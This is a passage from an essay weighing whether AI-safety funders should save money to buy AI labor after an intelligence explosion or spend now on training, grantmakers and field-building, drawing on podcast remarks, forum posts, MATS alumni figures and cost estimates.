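In the Forethought podcast conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a broader case for waiting. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI does most AI research. They think a philanthropist who invests well before it starts could plausibly multiply the money by 10 to 100, then buy AI labor that fully replaces people. Organisations that now grow slowly because they can't find enough good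 staff could expand much faster. MacAskill worries, though, that philanthropy may depend on learning from one real project after another, which AI labor couldn't speed up. Both think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

Shares in AI companies would probably grow most if AI advanced quickly, which is when AI labor would be most useful. But if AI advanced more slowly than expected, the shares would probably fall just when the field needed money for human researchers.

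### What the falling price leaves out

Roodman and Bye priced answers to test questions, but automated researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose that $4 of the $22 an hour pays for the AI model, roughly what Chen and colleagues estimated in August, and $18 pays for everything else. If the model's price fell by a factor of 13 and nothing else changed, an hour would still cost $18.31. After a year's wait, the $43,200 would buy about 2,360 hours, compared with 25,500 if the whole cost fell by a factor of 13. Computing power is also getting cheaper, but much more slowly.

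A commenter on the price estimate points out that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person who approves the result, and expects the total price to fall much more slowly. Cheaper work also isn't necessarily good enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had more than half of their Claude budget left when they finished the papers that reviewers rejected, so lower prices would not have helped them. A better reason to save is that later models may do research that today's models can't do at any price.

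AI companies may also be unwilling to sell enough AI labor. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expected the organisation to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026. That would pay for about nine days of Anthropic's computing. The computing capacity available for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but Anthropic's spending is also growing about fourfold a year.

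When AI labor becomes most useful for alignment, AI companies will probably also want it most for themselves, and they could raise the price or reserve their best models for their own researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the computing power that the company had publicly promised it, and an outside donor would have even less influence. A funder that plans to save should therefore try to negotiate access with AI companies in advance. It should also pay for some automated research now to learn which projects are worth expanding.

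### More money, but few people to spend it

Saved money will be worth less if many other donors give at the same time. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Much of this money may go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, but 2% of the cofounders' pledge would be more than twice the $1 billion that Muehlhauser expected for 2026.

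*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) discusses drawing on savings to give more before the money from Anthropic donors arrived. At the time, people were talking about a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic, a fifth of what it later reached.

Carol N (2026) develops this argument for the funding platform Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will have grown too, and the donor might supply only 1% of a trillion-dollar total. The example assumes that a donor's impact depends only on their share of the total, which can't be quite right because it implies that a field with a trillion dollars achieves no more than one with two billion. But money does buy less when many donors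 compete for the same few good projects.

A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and Carol N thinks 30–50% would be better. If a funder cares only about alignment and puts even odds on a deadline by then, the other 95% has an even chance of coming too late. MacAskill has wider aims and, according to Carol N, thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ so much in quality that money could still do a great deal of good later. A comment under the post quotes Mowshowitz's blunter view that, by the time a donor spends the savings, people will either have lost already or have plenty of funding.

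Even if timelines are short, it may be better to spend gradually. In an older model from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the recommended spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade if AGI is only a decade away. Over three years, this comes to about 14% of the money, ignoring investment returns. But the model assumes that more money instantly produces more research, and its author doesn't fully trust it.

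Somebody also has to decide what to fund. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough because nobody had time to assess them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the field will need dozens more grantmakers. They may be hard to find. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* points out that people who can tell what the field lacks usually have important jobs already and rarely want to leave them.

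Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and some readers doubted the shortage was so severe. One estimated there was already a grantmaker for every 28 people in AI safety. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations, including MATS, that could make good use of an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation might be doing well but want a wider range of donors, might fall below the funder's standard for additional money, or might be waiting for review.

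Alexander's point is fairly persuasive for training, because expanding an established fellowship takes less investigation than finding a founder for a new organisation. A lack of grantmakers is therefore a weak reason to delay a grant to expand a fellowship, though a lack of mentors may keep the fellowship from using the money well.

Training now can also make savings more useful. Carol N reports that MacAskill thinks the best projects to fund today are often those that help a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Training people to choose research problems and judge the results fits this description, because somebody will have to decide which automated research to buy.

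### Trainees who don't become researchers

Many people who train for research end up doing something else. Of the nine people whose careers Bergal describes in detail, five now mainly do other work: two make grants, two do field-building and one presents videos about AI. Nadeau went from an internship at Redwood to funding technical research at Coefficient Giving, and Kidd was a MATS fellow before running the programme. Bergal picked these examples, so they don't show what is typical, but they show that research training can produce some of the grantmakers the field lacks.

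The commenter who thinks research accounts for very little of the field's impact also credits people who build tools to help countries or companies coordinate. Another says field-builders are already putting more effort into finding policy researchers, managers, recruiters, and operations and communications staff. Bergal thinks many of the people whom large safety organisations are now hiring could do more good by starting a field-building organisation or joining one early. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, is unsure how many of them could do this, but thinks those who could should strongly consider it.

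If most of the benefit comes from such work, the date when AI replaces alignment researchers matters less. A person who explains AI risks to politicians might stay useful for years afterwards, provided the deadline hasn't passed. Suppose the median date for AI to replace that person is ten years away, and the median date for a researcher is three years away. After half a year of training, the person in policy would have more than three times as many expected useful years left as the researcher.

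Nobody has measured how much of the field's impact comes from research, and the commenter who thinks it is very little also considers most current alignment work useless. Even if the commenter is right, this is a poor argument for research fellowships, because someone heading for policy would probably learn more from a policy fellowship. A funder who agrees with the commenter should move money from research training to courses in policy, communication and management. AI labor would be a poor substitute for many of the people these courses train, because officials may take years to trust an adviser.

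### Does training speed up AI?

Alignment researchers learn skills that are also useful for making AI more powerful. Some trainees will take capabilities jobs, which could bring the deadline closer. In the comments on Bergal's post, Kidd reports that eight MATS alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 75% of alumni work in safety or security, as MATS reports, about 9% work on capabilities.

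Kidd thinks the programme could do much worse than 8 to 1 and still help. Kidd guesses that adding one typical safety researcher would offset the harm from 100 typical capabilities researchers, but also considers 10 a reasonable estimate. Each extra person makes a bigger difference in safety because the field is much smaller. In one commenter's example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, so a programme that adds 500 people to each group increases capabilities research by 5% and safety research by 50%.

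The same commenter calculates from MATS's 2024 survey that three alumni went into capabilities for every 100 in safety jobs. But only one of the 72 respondents had gone into capabilities, so the figure is weak evidence on whether 8 to 1 is too high or too low.

A better ratio may still leave the world worse off if the extra capabilities researchers bring the deadline forward so far that the safety researchers can't finish in time. Another commenter argues that methods for controlling today's models may help companies build stronger ones without solving the harder problem of aligning systems much smarter than people. If so, some of the eight in safety roles may also be speeding up AI.

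A few people can also matter more than all the rest. One critic argues that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to get people working on existential risk. If field-building is to blame for these companies, the critic thinks it has probably done much more harm than good. Bergal replies that field-building should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. Without that movement, Bergal thinks, people would understand these risks less and have less time to prepare.

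The historical dispute is hard to settle, but Bergal argues more convincingly that AI now attracts so much outside money and interest that new trainees are unlikely to speed it up much. If 9% of the 631 MATS alumni worked on capabilities, that would be about 60 people, or 0.6% of the 10,000 researchers in the commenter's example. A funder can reduce the risk further by checking which jobs a programme's alumni take. One commenter would favour programmes that lead to jobs that reward people for helping others understand AI over those that lead to jobs building more powerful systems.

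Saving for AI labor may also speed up AI. In the passage quoted below Carol N's post, Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI companies may accelerate the problem the donor wants to solve. Buying existing shares gives a company no new money directly. But a funder who later buys AI labor pays the company that provides it, which can spend the money on its next model.
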